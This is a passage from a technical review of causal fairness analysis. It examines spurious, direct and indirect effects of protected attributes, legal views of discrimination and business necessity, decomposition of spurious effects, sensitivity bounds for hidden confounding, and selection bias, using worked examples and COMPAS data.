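The raw gap in the stories is thus about 10.6 points. More than half of it is spurious, but someone who assumed that race has no parents would attribute all of it to race. Since race, sex and age come from the survey in both rows, the groups differ in age and sex by the same amount. The larger spurious effect must therefore come from how strongly the model connects age and sex with education, income or marijuana use. The direct effect is a separate error, because minority people in the stories are more likely to smoke marijuana than otherwise similar white people, while the survey shows the opposite.

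A spurious effect can also make a real disparity look smaller. In a health survey, minority respondents have a higher risk of diabetes through the direct path (5.7 points) and the indirect path (2.7 points). They are also younger on average, and this spurious effect lowers their risk by 5.2 points. When Qwen 3.5 27B generates all the variables, the spurious effect shrinks to −1.6 points, not statistically different from zero, and the direct and indirect effects both change sign.

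### Removing chosen effects

Other recent work uses the decomposition to decide what a fair system should change. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) applies the standard fairness model to synthetic data that a language model helps generate, and counts associations between X and Z as part of the spurious effect.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* lets users choose which effects to remove from generated text. In its main example, an analyst supplies a person's sex and age and asks for a story about their education, employment and salary. Education is both an outcome of sex and a mediator between sex and salary, so the method calculates direct, indirect and spurious effects for each generated attribute. The analyst might remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the paths through education as a business necessity. The user decides separately whether to remove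 the spurious effect, because business necessity exceptions apply only to causal paths.

The method first alters a model of the population to remove the chosen effects, then generates the attributes that the prompt requests. If someone supplies a person's salary and asks the language model to guess their sex, the guess therefore depends on how sex and salary would be related in the altered population, not on how they are related now.

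Some criteria based on causal paths do not cover the spurious effect. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) propose a criterion for continuous attributes such as age, for which comparing every pair of values is impractical. It requires that a small change in the attribute leave the prediction unchanged along forbidden paths. They prove that if this holds for all directed paths, the counterfactual direct and indirect effects are zero. The proof does not extend to the spurious effect, so predictions that satisfy the criterion can still differ between age groups because of a common cause.

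## Whether a disparity from a common cause is discrimination

Judges could agree that education explains the whole hiring gap in the lawsuit and still disagree about whether such a gap is discrimination. Two hypothetical cases with the same figures show what the disagreement is about.

A firm hires 30% of applicants with low education and 70% of those with high education, whatever their religion. Among the applicants, 80% of believers and 20% of non-believers have low education, so the firm hires 38% of believers and 62% of non-believers.

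A bank approves 30% of loan applicants from some neighbourhoods and 70% from others, whatever their race. Because of past segregation, 80% of black applicants but only 20% of white applicants live where the approval rate is low. The bank therefore approves 38% of black and 62% of white applicants.

Each gap is 24 points. If the history of segregation links race and address, and race does not itself determine where an applicant lives, both gaps are entirely spurious.

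### Discrimination as an effect of the attribute

The argument for acquitting both the firm and the bank has three premises:

1. To discriminate against people by religion or race is to treat them worse because of it.
2. People are treated worse because of an attribute only if they would have fared better without it.
3. When a gap comes from a common cause, changing the attribute would change neither the common cause nor the decision.

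Such a gap is therefore not discrimination. Zhang, Wu and Wu's discovery method relies on this view, since it measures only effects of the attribute. FairPFN does too, because Robertson and colleagues train it to remove only those effects. Plečko and Bareinboim formalize the criterion as "causal fairness", which requires that X have no direct or mediated effect on Y. They contrast it with "total fairness", which also requires that X and Y have no common cause. The firm and the bank satisfy causal fairness but not total fairness.

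The view fits the but-for test well. A rejected believer with low education would have had the same chance as a non-believer with the same education, so the applicant's religion did not reduce that chance.

Other legal requirements of causation offer less support than they appear to for the view that a disparity from a common cause is not discrimination. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, American plaintiffs often have to show a strong causal connection between the practice they challenge and the disparity. The cause in this requirement is the practice, not the attribute. The firm's preference for education causes the gap, since the gap would disappear if the firm hired at random. A believer could therefore meet the requirement even though religion has no effect on hiring.

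Redlining is the harder case for this view. Zhang, Wu and Wu can count it as discrimination because they draw an arrow from race to zip code, which makes the path causal. If a common historical cause links the two instead, the same method finds no discrimination, even though the bank applies the same rule and turns away the same number of black applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim would replace the arrow with a double-headed one, which represents a common cause. They note that China's one-child policy, which mainly affected cities, raised the proportion of boys there, and that some cities are segregated by religion.

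A defender of the effect view could reply that the bank may have chosen its neighbourhoods because of who lived there, in which case race influenced the rule itself. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, an American federal agency, drew the district boundaries on its redlining maps explicitly by the racial makeup of residents. But a diagram whose variables describe individual applicants cannot represent the reasons behind a rule, so the discovery method would not detect this influence either.

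### Discrimination as a burden on a group

Zhang and Bareinboim define indirect discrimination differently, as treating people according to factors that lack adequate justification and are "somewhat related" to the protected attribute. A factor can be related to religion without being an effect of it, because the two can share a common cause. They therefore divide indirect discrimination into a causal kind, which runs through mediators, and a spurious kind, which runs through common causes.

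One argument in their favour is that the decision-maker plays the same part in the two kinds. In the Berkeley example, the university controls only how much the choice of department counts. Plečko and Bareinboim remark that society may be to blame if few women apply to certain departments, while the university may not be discriminating. The firm likewise controls only how much education counts. If the law examines neutral rules that disadvantage women through their choice of department, it is not obvious why it should ignore neutral rules that disadvantage believers through their schooling. Supporters of the effect view can answer that a woman in the Berkeley example would have had a better chance as a man, whereas a believer would have gained nothing by being a non-believer.

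A more serious difficulty is that almost any useful criterion is more common in some groups than in others. The formal condition for total fairness fails if even one variable influences both X and Y, so nearly every employer would count as discriminating. (As printed, the condition fails even more easily, because it also counts influences on Y that run through X. This would make every effect of X spurious as well, which cannot be the intention.)

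Zhang and Bareinboim avoid this conclusion because their definition of indirect discrimination takes justification into account. They stipulate that education is critical to the firm's success and a legitimate ground for hiring, so the firm is not guilty of indirect discrimination, even though they call the path from education "spurious discrimination". The term describes where a disparity comes from, and whether it is wrongful depends on a further judgement about education.

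Requiring equal rates would not avoid that judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that in linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with zero total variation almost never has direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero. A lender could equalise rates by offsetting a spurious disadvantage with a direct preference, or the reverse.

### Business necessity

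If justification matters, the firm and the bank can receive different verdicts despite their identical figures. An employer or lender can defend against a claim of disparate impact by arguing business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate need, such as finding people who can do the job. The firm can make this argument about education. The bank would have to make it about neighbourhoods, perhaps by arguing that houses in some of them are poor security for a loan, and a court might well reject that.

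In the 2024 book version of *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim describe a range of fairness requirements. The weakest requires only that the attribute have no direct effect. The strictest also rules out any disparity that arises through other variables. Business necessity determines where in this range a case falls.

Their test for discrimination, the "Fairness Cookbook", turns this into a procedure:

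1. Sort the variables into the groups of the standard fairness model.
2. Decide which groups business necessity covers: the common causes Z, the mediators W, both or neither.
3. Estimate the direct effect. If its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, there is evidence of disparate treatment.
4. Estimate the indirect effect unless W is exempt, and the spurious effect unless Z is exempt. If either interval excludes zero, there is evidence of disparate impact.

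Business necessity can never excuse a direct effect in this procedure. An analyst would exempt education for the firm, so the 24 points would not count against the firm. For the bank, an analyst who did not exempt the neighbourhood would report disparate impact.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the procedure to the salaries of US government employees in 2018 census data. Men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The direct effect was $9,980, the indirect effect through family status, education and work was $5,126, and the spurious effect was −$1,675. The common causes were age, race and nationality, and the analyst in their example decides that differences due to these are not discriminatory. Without that decision, the spurious effect would have been evidence of disparate impact too, because its confidence interval excludes zero. That disparate impact would have been against men, because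 the three figures roughly add up to the gap only if the common causes narrow it.

The same choice determines how they repair decisions. Their algorithm goes through Z, W and Y in turn. If a variable is not exempt, the algorithm maps its distribution in one group onto its distribution in the other, among people with corresponding values of the earlier variables. It would thus give the bank's black applicants the mix of neighbourhoods that white applicants have, and the bank would decide as if the black applicants lived in those neighbourhoods. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this removes the spurious effect if Z is not exempt and the indirect effect if W is not exempt. It removes the direct effect in every case.

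However, exempting a variable is a crude way to represent a legal defence. Education might be a legitimate hiring criterion but deserve less weight than the firm gives it. If highly educated applicants were only slightly better at the job, a 40-point advantage in hiring would be hard to defend as a necessity, but the procedure exempts the advantage whatever its size.

The history behind an association can also matter. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company hires accountants by their score on a test. Older candidates do better, and women do better than men of the same age. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the women who apply are younger. Their greater ability at a given age raises their chance of being hired by 14 percentage points, and their lower age reduces it by 14, so the company hires men and women at the same rate. Plečko and Bareinboim would find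 this acceptable if women leave willingly for other careers, but think it could reasonably count as unfair if adverse conditions drive them out. Age is the common factor in both cases and predicts performance equally well, so a rule based only on whether age is exempt would treat the two cases the same way.

Robertson and colleagues' FairPFN paper calls the spurious effect "legally admissible" and attributes this to Plečko and Bareinboim. Their Cookbook, however, treats a spurious effect as evidence of disparate impact unless business necessity covers the common causes. The claim is right about the firm and about the census example, where the analyst exempts age, race and nationality, but wrong about the bank. It also conflicts with the paper's own statement that the Cookbook's three effects, including the spurious one, align with disparate treatment and disparate impact. In any case, a procedure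 that two computer scientists propose for assessing legal claims cannot establish what a court would admit.

### Starting from social conditions

Tang and colleagues object to comparing groups defined by a protected attribute, which is where all these views start. They are concerned with structural injustice, in which institutions and surroundings perpetuate earlier injustices even after people have stopped discriminating. They argue, roughly, that conditions such as school funding or pollution affect everyone who lives in a place, whatever their group, and that members of the same group live in different places. They conclude that comparing groups misses much of the harm and that an audit should measure the conditions themselves.

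They call these conditions social determinants. A social determinant describes a setting, such as a neighbourhood or a school, rather than a person. Social forces must largely explain why it differs between settings, and if it is an average over people, the boundaries of the setting must not depend on those people's characteristics. School funding in a zip code area qualifies, but the zip code itself does not, because it is only a label that nobody can improve. The racial composition of a zip code area also qualifies, but that of a historical redlining district does not, because officials drew the district's boundaries by race.

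On this view, an auditor of the bank would look at the one in five white applicants who live in a neighbourhood with a 30% approval rate. A racial comparison leaves them out, though their chance of approval is as poor as that of the black applicants there. If black and white applicants lived in the same neighbourhoods in equal proportions, the spurious effect would be zero, but residents of the worst neighbourhoods would be no better off. Similarly, an auditor of the firm would ask why some applicants, believers or not, had so little schooling, and whether poorly funded schools were the reason.

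Tang and colleagues support the argument with census data on African American women in California. Their median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. This shows that income varies widely within a single group, but not that the areas caused the difference, because people with low incomes move to cheaper areas and indices of deprivation usually include local incomes. In a second example, from medical records, white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening on average more than three years later than those in rich areas, though one healthcare system applied the same guideline to both.

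Early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings in a simulation that gave women in poor areas the screening ages of women in rich areas.

Their theoretical model is closer to the problem of common causes. It has a rich region and a poor one, and minority applicants to a selective college are concentrated in the poor one. Within each region, academic preparation does not depend on race, so the racial gap in preparation comes entirely from the link between race and region. In a diagram where history produces that link, the gap is purely spurious. Tang and colleagues prove that a racial quota can make admission harder for non-minority applicants from the poor region than for minority applicants from the rich one. Only a large enough difference between the regions prevents this, so the harm becomes more likely as the regions become more equal.

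They also argue that the effect of race is no substitute for the effect of a neighbourhood. An arrow from race to education may summarise the influence of local schools, but the analyst then calculates what would happen if race changed, when it would be more useful to know what would happen if the schools changed. This is a good objection to the effect view, but a weaker one to the standard fairness model, where school funding can be one of the common causes. Some difficulty remains even there, because a neighbourhood's condition partly depends on its residents. Raising one person's income slightly changes the neighbourhood for everyone else, and diagrams of separate individuals omit this feedback.

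None of this settles whether the firm or the bank discriminates. Tang and colleagues treat structural injustice as a different kind of unfairness from discrimination, and the measure they propose, "social determinant parity", compares outcomes between more and less deprived areas instead of between races. A court deciding a claim of racial discrimination would still need one of the other views.

### Dividing the spurious effect among common causes

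Judging each common cause separately requires knowing how much each contributes to the disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court case about COMPAS in which the judge allows the use of age but not sex. The spurious effect of race combines the contributions of both, so it does not show how much of the disparity is due to sex.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, propose a way to divide it. They begin with the difference between observing X and setting it:

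Exp-SE_x(y) = P(y | x) − P(y | do(x))

They call this the experimental spurious effect. It concerns one group at a time, and the two groups' values combine with the total effect to give the total variation:

TV = TE + Exp-SE_x1(y) − Exp-SE_x0(y)

The firm's hiring rate would be 50% whichever religion everybody was assigned. The experimental spurious effect is therefore 0.38 − 0.50 = −0.12 for believers and 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 for non-believers, and the formula gives 0 − 0.12 − 0.12 = −0.24.

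The division relies on what one learns from a person's group. On hearing that an applicant is a believer, one should revise one's beliefs about the background variables behind religion, and so expect less education. Revising all these beliefs leads to P(y | x). Leaving the beliefs about the common causes as they were leads to P(y | do(x)). Plečko and Bareinboim move from one to the other in steps:

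1. List the common causes Z1, …, Zk so that each comes after any that influence it. Each has its own background variable, U1, …, Uk.
2. Start from P(y | x), with all beliefs revised.
3. Return U1 to its distribution in the whole population, keep the other beliefs revised, and calculate the new probability of y. The drop is the contribution of U1.
4. Do the same for U2 and so on, until the result is P(y | do(x)).

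The contributions add up to the whole effect because each step begins where the previous one ended. After i steps, the probability is

Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z_{i+1}, …, z_k | z_1, …, z_i, x) · P(z_1, …, z_i)

The first i common causes follow their population distribution, while the rest follow the distribution expected in group x given the values of the first i. Every term can be estimated from records.

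In an example from the paper, half the population has Z1 = 1. The probability that Z2 = 1 is 0.4 + 0.2·Z1, the probability that X = 1 is 0.3 + 0.2·Z1 + 0.2·Z2, and Y = X + Z1 + Z2. One could read Z1 as growing up in a rich neighbourhood, Z2 as high education and Y as a score that a firm gives applicants. The average score for X = 1 is then:

| Beliefs returned to the population distribution | Average score | Contribution |
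|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | |
| Neighbourhood | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| Neighbourhood and education | 2.00 | 0.10 |

The paper prints 0.06 and 0.18 because its calculation uses the share of highly educated people from rich neighbourhoods for people from poor neighbourhoods too. The table shows the corrected figures.

A variable's contribution does not measure how much the firm uses it. Suppose the firm scored applicants by education alone, so that Y = Z2. The spurious effect would be 0.12, and the procedure would still attribute about 0.02 of it to neighbourhood, because neighbourhood influences education. A judge who forbids the firm to use neighbourhood would not object to this, but a judge who thinks neighbourhood should not disadvantage applicants even indirectly would object to the 0.02.

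### Order and hidden causes

The order of the steps matters. If Z1 influences Z2, an analyst cannot begin with U2, because the value of U2 alone does not determine Z2. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models that generate the same records, so an analyst could not tell them apart with any amount of data. Yet returning only U2 to its population distribution gives an average outcome of 1 in one model and 0.93 in the other.

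If neither common cause influences the other, they can be taken in either order, but the order can change how much each contributes to the spurious effect. If the example is changed so that Z1 no longer influences Z2 and each equals 1 for half the population, the spurious effect is 0.20. Whichever cause comes first contributes 0.096 and the other 0.104, although the two play identical roles. The difference is small here but may be larger in other cases.

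The division is more complicated when a hidden cause influences both X and Z1, because the contribution then belongs to the hidden cause and not to Z1. Plečko and Bareinboim divide the spurious effect among all background variables that influence X and also influence Y by a route that avoids X. The contributions again add up to the spurious effect. In their example, one hidden cause links X to Z1 and contributes 1/24, and another links X to Z2 and contributes 1/8, for a total spurious effect of 1/6.

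These shares come from the full equations of the model, which an analyst would not have. The paper also gives conditions under which records alone should be enough, and this example meets them. But the formulas it derives for the example give 1/12 for each hidden cause, which contradicts its own calculation. The proof assumes that X and Z1 together screen off the first hidden cause from Y. They do not, because both hidden causes influence X. Among people with X = 1, one hidden cause is therefore informative about the other, which affects Y through Z2. Until someone repairs this result, estimates of what each hidden cause contributes are doubtful.

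### The COMPAS result

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to the high-risk classifications by COMPAS. For white defendants they find:

| | Experimental spurious effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.004 | ±0.002 |
| Age | −0.022 | ±0.004 |
| Total | −0.026 | ±0.004 |

The total means that the share of white defendants whom COMPAS classifies as high-risk is 2.6 percentage points lower than it would be for all defendants if everyone were white. White defendants differ from the others in age and sex, and age accounts for about 85% of the effect.

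In the imagined court case, the judge's ruling would leave only the 0.4 points from sex. That is far below Zhang, Wu and Wu's five-point threshold, but its interval excludes zero, so it would still be evidence of disparate impact by the Cookbook's standard. The figures cover only white defendants, and a full account of the racial gap would need the same breakdown for the other defendants.

The split between sex and age is less certain than the total. Neither causes race, so their association with it presumably has hidden historical causes, which raises the same doubts as dividing any effect among hidden causes. It is safer to read the figures as describing what happens when white defendants are given first the sex ratio of all defendants and then the age distribution of all defendants as well. The researchers report only this order, and starting with age might change the shares somewhat.

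## Common causes that are not measured

To compare believers with equally educated non-believers, an auditor needs records of their education. Suppose the firm with 1,000 applicants kept none. Its files show only that it hired 140 of 500 believers and 310 of 500 non-believers. The auditor also has to know how many of the believers the firm would have hired had they been non-believers, and the files fit very different answers:

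| How the firm decides | Believers it would have hired as non-believers | Effect of religion on believers | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By education, with a 10-point penalty for belief | 190 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| By religion alone | 310 | −0.34 | 0 |
| By education alone | 140 | 0 | −0.34 |

In the last row, the firm hires one in six applicants with low education and 11 in 15 of those with high education. All three firms would produce the same records, so a larger sample would not tell them apart. Statisticians say that such effects are not identifiable. *Causal Humility* (2026) lists hidden common causes and doubts about the diagram itself as reasons that causal claims about fairness are unstable.

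A hidden cause can bias estimates of discrimination if it links X to the mediators or the outcome, but not if it links X only to the recorded common causes Z, as the strict upbringing does. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives the example of a bank that estimates whether immigrant workers will repay a loan. Race may influence both immigration and credit history, but an auditor may be unable to account for it because laws meant to protect applicants forbid the collection of data on race in various countries.

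### What an experiment would have to measure

Zhang and Bareinboim call the standard fairness model with hidden common causes the "extended model". They prove that one can still calculate the direct, indirect and spurious effects in this model from three distributions:

- P(w | x), the addresses of each group, which the records contain;
- P(Y_x = y | x′), the hiring rate that group x′ would have if its religion were x;
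- P(Y_{x,w} = y | x′, w′), the hiring rate that members of group x′ with address w′ would have if someone set their religion to x and their address to w.

The spurious effect needs only P(Y_x = y | x′) and the observed hiring rate. The other two effects also need the rate at which the firm would hire believers if it took them for non-believers but they kept their own addresses. Since these addresses are in the records, one can average over them:

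P(Y_{x,W_x′} = y | x′) = Σ_w P(Y_{x,w} = y | x′, w) · P(w | x′)

Education does not appear in the formula, so the experimenter need not know what the common causes are.

Zhang and Bareinboim propose measuring the two counterfactual rates with a randomisation procedure that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl published in 2015. The procedure records which treatment each person would otherwise have had, then assigns a treatment at random. An ordinary randomised trial doesn't include the first step. In medicine, for example, a doctor could write down which drug they would prescribe before a coin toss decides which one the patient gets. The results then show how patients who would normally get one drug do on the other.

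To change race or sex, an experimenter would have to change a person's group before it had influenced their schooling, address or anything else. Only the perceived group is easy to change, as in the experiments with fictitious patients. An experimenter could send the firm real applicants' files with the stated religion changed and the address left the same. This would measure P(Y_{x,w} = y | x′, w) for religion as the firm perceives it, which is enough for the direct effect. It would not separate the indirect effect from the spurious one, because doing so requires knowing where believers would have lived as non-believers. Zhang and Bareinboim tested their theorem only on simulated data, where a researcher can set X directly.

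### Sensitivity analysis

Without an experiment, an auditor can still ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The auditor assumes a strength for the hidden cause, estimates the effect, and repeats this with stronger hidden causes until the effect could be zero. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

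Kilbertus and colleagues applied the idea to counterfactual fairness. In their main example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their college grades and admission test scores, both of which race influences. A common way to build a counterfactually fair predictor is to use only the residuals, the part of each variable that its parents in the diagram do not explain. This method assumes that the two residuals are independent. If a hidden cause affects both college grades and test scores, the estimated residuals may still depend on race.

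Kilbertus and colleagues let the residuals have a correlation p and refit the model. They use the new model to generate the grades and scores each student would have had with a different race. Their measure of unfairness is the average squared difference between the predictions for the real and the counterfactual student. With more than two variables, they search for the combination of correlations, up to a limit p_max, that produces the most unfairness.

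They tried this on the law school data and on a survey of British health service staff. At every correlation they tested, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary predictors. But the comparison is loose, because they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's output, not by how much a change of race would alter their predictions. The method also lets hidden causes link only the other variables to one another, never to race, so it cannot handle a hidden common cause of X and Y.

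Schröder and colleagues include hidden causes of X. They limit their strength with a sensitivity parameter Γ, which is at least 1. For an attribute with two values, the limit is

1/Γ ≤ odds(x1 | z, u) / odds(x1 | z) ≤ Γ

where u is the hidden cause and odds(x1 | z) is P(x1 | z) / P(x0 | z). Learning u can therefore multiply or divide the odds that someone belongs to group x1 by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. They use a more general version, which also covers attributes with more than two values and sets separate limits for the mediator and the outcome.

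### Reading the intervals

The limit also means that, among people with the same z, no kind of person can be more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other. This makes it easy to calculate the bounds for the firm without education records.

The firm hired 62% of non-believers and rejected 38%. If Γ is 2, the people it would hire as non-believers must be at least half as common among believers, which is 31%. The people it would reject must also be at least half as common, which is 19%, so it would hire at most 81%. P(Y_x0 = y | x1) is therefore between 0.31 and 0.81. Subtracting 0.62 gives the spurious effect, and subtracting the whole range from the believers' actual rate of 0.28 gives the effect of religion:

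| Limit on hidden confounding | Spurious effect | Effect of religion on believers |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Γ = 2 | −0.31 to 0.19 | −0.53 to −0.03 |
| Γ = 4 | −0.465 to 0.285 | −0.625 to 0.125 |
| None | −0.62 to 0.38 | −0.72 to 0.28 |

With Γ = 2, the interval for the effect of religion excludes zero. The auditor may conclude that religion reduced believers' chances of getting a job, unless some hidden cause more than doubles the odds of being a believer or cuts them by more than half. The effect could be only 3 points, below the 0.05 threshold of Zhang, Wu and Wu. To show an effect above that threshold, the auditor would have to justify a Γ below about 1.9.

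Once Γ reaches about 2.2, the interval includes zero, and the auditor can no longer tell whether religion made any difference. The firm may still have discriminated, because the interval also includes very large effects. Schröder and colleagues describe the smallest Γ at which the interval includes zero as the confounding "necessary to consider the data fair". That description is too generous, because a hidden cause of that strength makes it possible that the firm is fair, but not probable.

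In this example the correct limit is 4, because low education is four times as common among believers as among non-believers. An auditor who knew this but had no individual records of education could not reach a verdict. The interval for Γ = 2 still happens to contain the true effect of −0.10, because the bounds allow for a hidden cause that influences hiring as strongly as possible, and education's influence is weaker.

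The interval for the spurious effect includes zero for every value of Γ, because it is always possible that the firm has no hidden common cause. If the records contain no common causes, sensitivity analysis cannot prove that one exists.

Much therefore depends on the choice of Γ. Schröder and colleagues suggest comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones, since experts can often say that it is no stronger than some multiple of a known factor. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports an audit with a verdict of "NonCompliant", because the lower end of the 95% interval stayed above a threshold of 0.05 at every strength of confounding tested. The lower end was about 0.21 at the strongest confounding, which the paper measures on its own scale. The verdict holds only if no hidden cause is much stronger than the strongest one tested, and the paper claims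 robustness only to "modest" confounding.

### Training a predictor against the worst case

When the data include some common causes and mediators, the bounds for the spurious effect take this form:

SE± = [Σ_{z,w} P±(y | x0, w, z) · P±(w | x0, z) · P(z) − P(x0) · P(y | x0)] / P(x1) − P(y | x0)

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities in the records, shifted up or down as far as Γ allows. The sum is what the hiring rate would be if everyone were a non-believer. Subtracting the contribution of the actual non-believers and dividing by the proportion of believers gives P(Y_x0 = y | x1), as in the example.

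The bounds for the direct and indirect effects have a similar structure, but the printed formula for the direct effect repeats a mistake of the no-parents method. Even when Γ is 1, it gives −0.12 instead of zero for the firm that ignores religion. Replacing P(z) with P(z | x1) in the second sum corrects this when Γ = 1. All the bounds also assume that no hidden cause links the mediator to the outcome, such as family connections that help applicants find both a home and a job.

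Schröder and colleagues use the bounds to train a neural network whose predictions should be fair even in the worst case. The network minimises its prediction error under the condition that

max(|CF⁺|, |CF⁻|) ≤ γ

where CF stands for each of the three effects in turn and γ is the largest effect the user will accept. Training goes as follows:

1. Estimate P(x | z) and P(w | x, z) from the data.
2. Let the network predict everyone's outcome.
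3. Calculate the upper and lower bounds for each effect on these predictions.
4. Penalise the network if either bound is further from zero than γ, adjust it, and return to step 2.

The prediction is a known function of X, W and Z, so only the distribution of the mediator remains uncertain.

The table below gives the average bounds over five runs on one simulated dataset, with γ = 0.02. The last column is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

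| Predictor | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The worst-case predictor lost much more accuracy in other simulations. Across eight datasets, its ranking accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.76, compared with 0.75 to 0.92 for the ordinary predictor.

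These simulations are a weak test of hidden confounding. The "confounding level" is the mean of the hidden variable, whose variance is only e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, so everyone in a dataset has nearly the same value and the variable can hardly make the groups differ. In the dataset above, it also affects only X and the true outcome. It cannot distort the effects of X on a prediction that depends only on X, W and Z, so the larger direct effect in the second row must have another source. The table shows that the training largely enforces its constraints, but not how well it would work with a strong hidden cause.

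Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders from an American survey of inmates. Race was the sensitive attribute X, the offender's criminal history was the mediator, and they treated citizenship and the family's criminal history as hidden. The ordinary predictor gave non-white offenders much longer sentences than white ones. The worst-case predictor, with Γ = 2, gave both groups similar sentences, but its mean squared error was 4.96 instead of 3.24. Most of this increase seems to come from requiring fairness at all, because raising Γ from 1 to 4 increased the error very little. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the bounds cannot be checked against them.

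### Bounds without a limit on the hidden cause

Some researchers look for the full range of effect values that fit the data and the diagram, instead of guessing the strength of a hidden cause. This approach is called partial identification, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* also uses it. If the records contain only X and Y, the result is of little use because the interval for each effect is exactly 1 wide and always includes zero, as in the last row of the table for the firm. Narrower bounds have to come from other variables and from the absence of certain arrows in the diagram.

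*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* describes an algorithm for categorical data:

1. Learn the diagrams that fit the data with FCI, a search procedure that allows for hidden causes.
2. Discard the diagrams that contradict what the analyst knows about the subject.
3. For each remaining diagram, draw thousands of complete models, each with its own functions and distribution of hidden variables.
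4. Calculate the effect in every model and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 3 has to handle hidden variables that could take any number of values. The researchers prove that a limited number is always enough to reproduce both the observed data and the effect in question. For example, if hidden causes connect four variables with two values each, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough. The algorithm then alternates between guessing each person's hidden values from the current model and drawing a new model from those guesses. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method.

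In a simulation with 50,000 people, the 95% intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The researchers then examined COMPAS. The outcome was a risk score above 5 out of 10, and they reduced every variable to two values. With signs arranged so that the parts add up to the gap, the intervals were:

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
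| African-American minus other defendants | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
| Men minus women | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

The interval for race is only four points wide because the diagram contains no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect equals the observed gap. An auditor who believes that race influences how often the police arrest someone would draw an arrow from race to prior offences and get a wider interval. The researchers also misread the result when they say that other defendants would have been 23 to 27 points more likely to get a high score had they been African-American. In their diagram, changing a defendant's race would not change the score. They still consider the gap unfair,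 because an algorithm may infer and use a hidden factor such as a defendant's zip code.

For age, the interval for the direct effect excludes zero, which suggests that COMPAS lowers the scores of older defendants because of their age. But the interval does not cover the worst case, because it leaves out 5% of the sampled models, and where the data fit several models equally well, the analyst's starting assumptions determine how often each one appears. The researchers suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest values among all samples. The conclusion is also sensitive to the direction of the comparison. For the change from under 30 to over 30, instead of the reverse, the interval is −0.235 to 0.001, which just includes zero.

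Some of the width may come from the sampling. The three parts of the age gap must add up to −0.202, a total that the records determine apart from a small sampling error. In the sampled models, however, the sum ranges from −0.340 to −0.141, so some models probably fit the records poorly. The researchers mention that the algorithm did not converge in another calculation for age and seemed to have more difficulty with sex than with race or age.

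## Selection into the data

A dataset of law school applicants leaves out everyone who did not apply. If an attribute affects who applies, it can be associated with other variables among the applicants, even though nothing causes it and it shares no hidden cause with them.

Suppose a population contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group have high ability. Sex and ability are then independent, but both influence who applies:

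| | Men who apply | Women who apply |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Low ability | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Share of applicants with high ability | 67% | 80% |

The school ignores sex and admits 70% of applicants with high ability and 10% of the others. It therefore admits 50% of the men and 58% of the women who apply. Sex has no parents in the causal diagram, yet the 8-point gap does not come from any effect of sex on ability or on the school's decisions.

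Let S be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The path sex → S ← ability → admission connects sex and admission. Two arrows point into S, which makes it a collider, and a collider normally blocks a path. But a dataset of applicants contains only people with S = 1, which opens the path. The path begins with an arrow out of sex, so it is not a back-door path, and assuming that sex has no parents does not rule it out.

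Genetic data may contain a real example. No known mechanism makes gene variants outside the sex chromosomes more common in one sex at conception. Yet Pirastu, Cordioli and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic analyses identify widespread sex-differential participation bias*, found 158 places outside those chromosomes where variant frequencies differed between men and women, among 2.5 million research participants from the testing company 23andMe. These differences made sex look slightly heritable (3.0%). The figure was 2.3% in UK Biobank, which also relies on volunteers, but not significantly above zero in three studies that needed little or no effort from participants. The researchers conclude that some heritable traits have different effects on men's and women's willingness to take part. For instance, variants associated with more education were more common in women than in men in UK Biobank,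 but the reverse was true in 23andMe.

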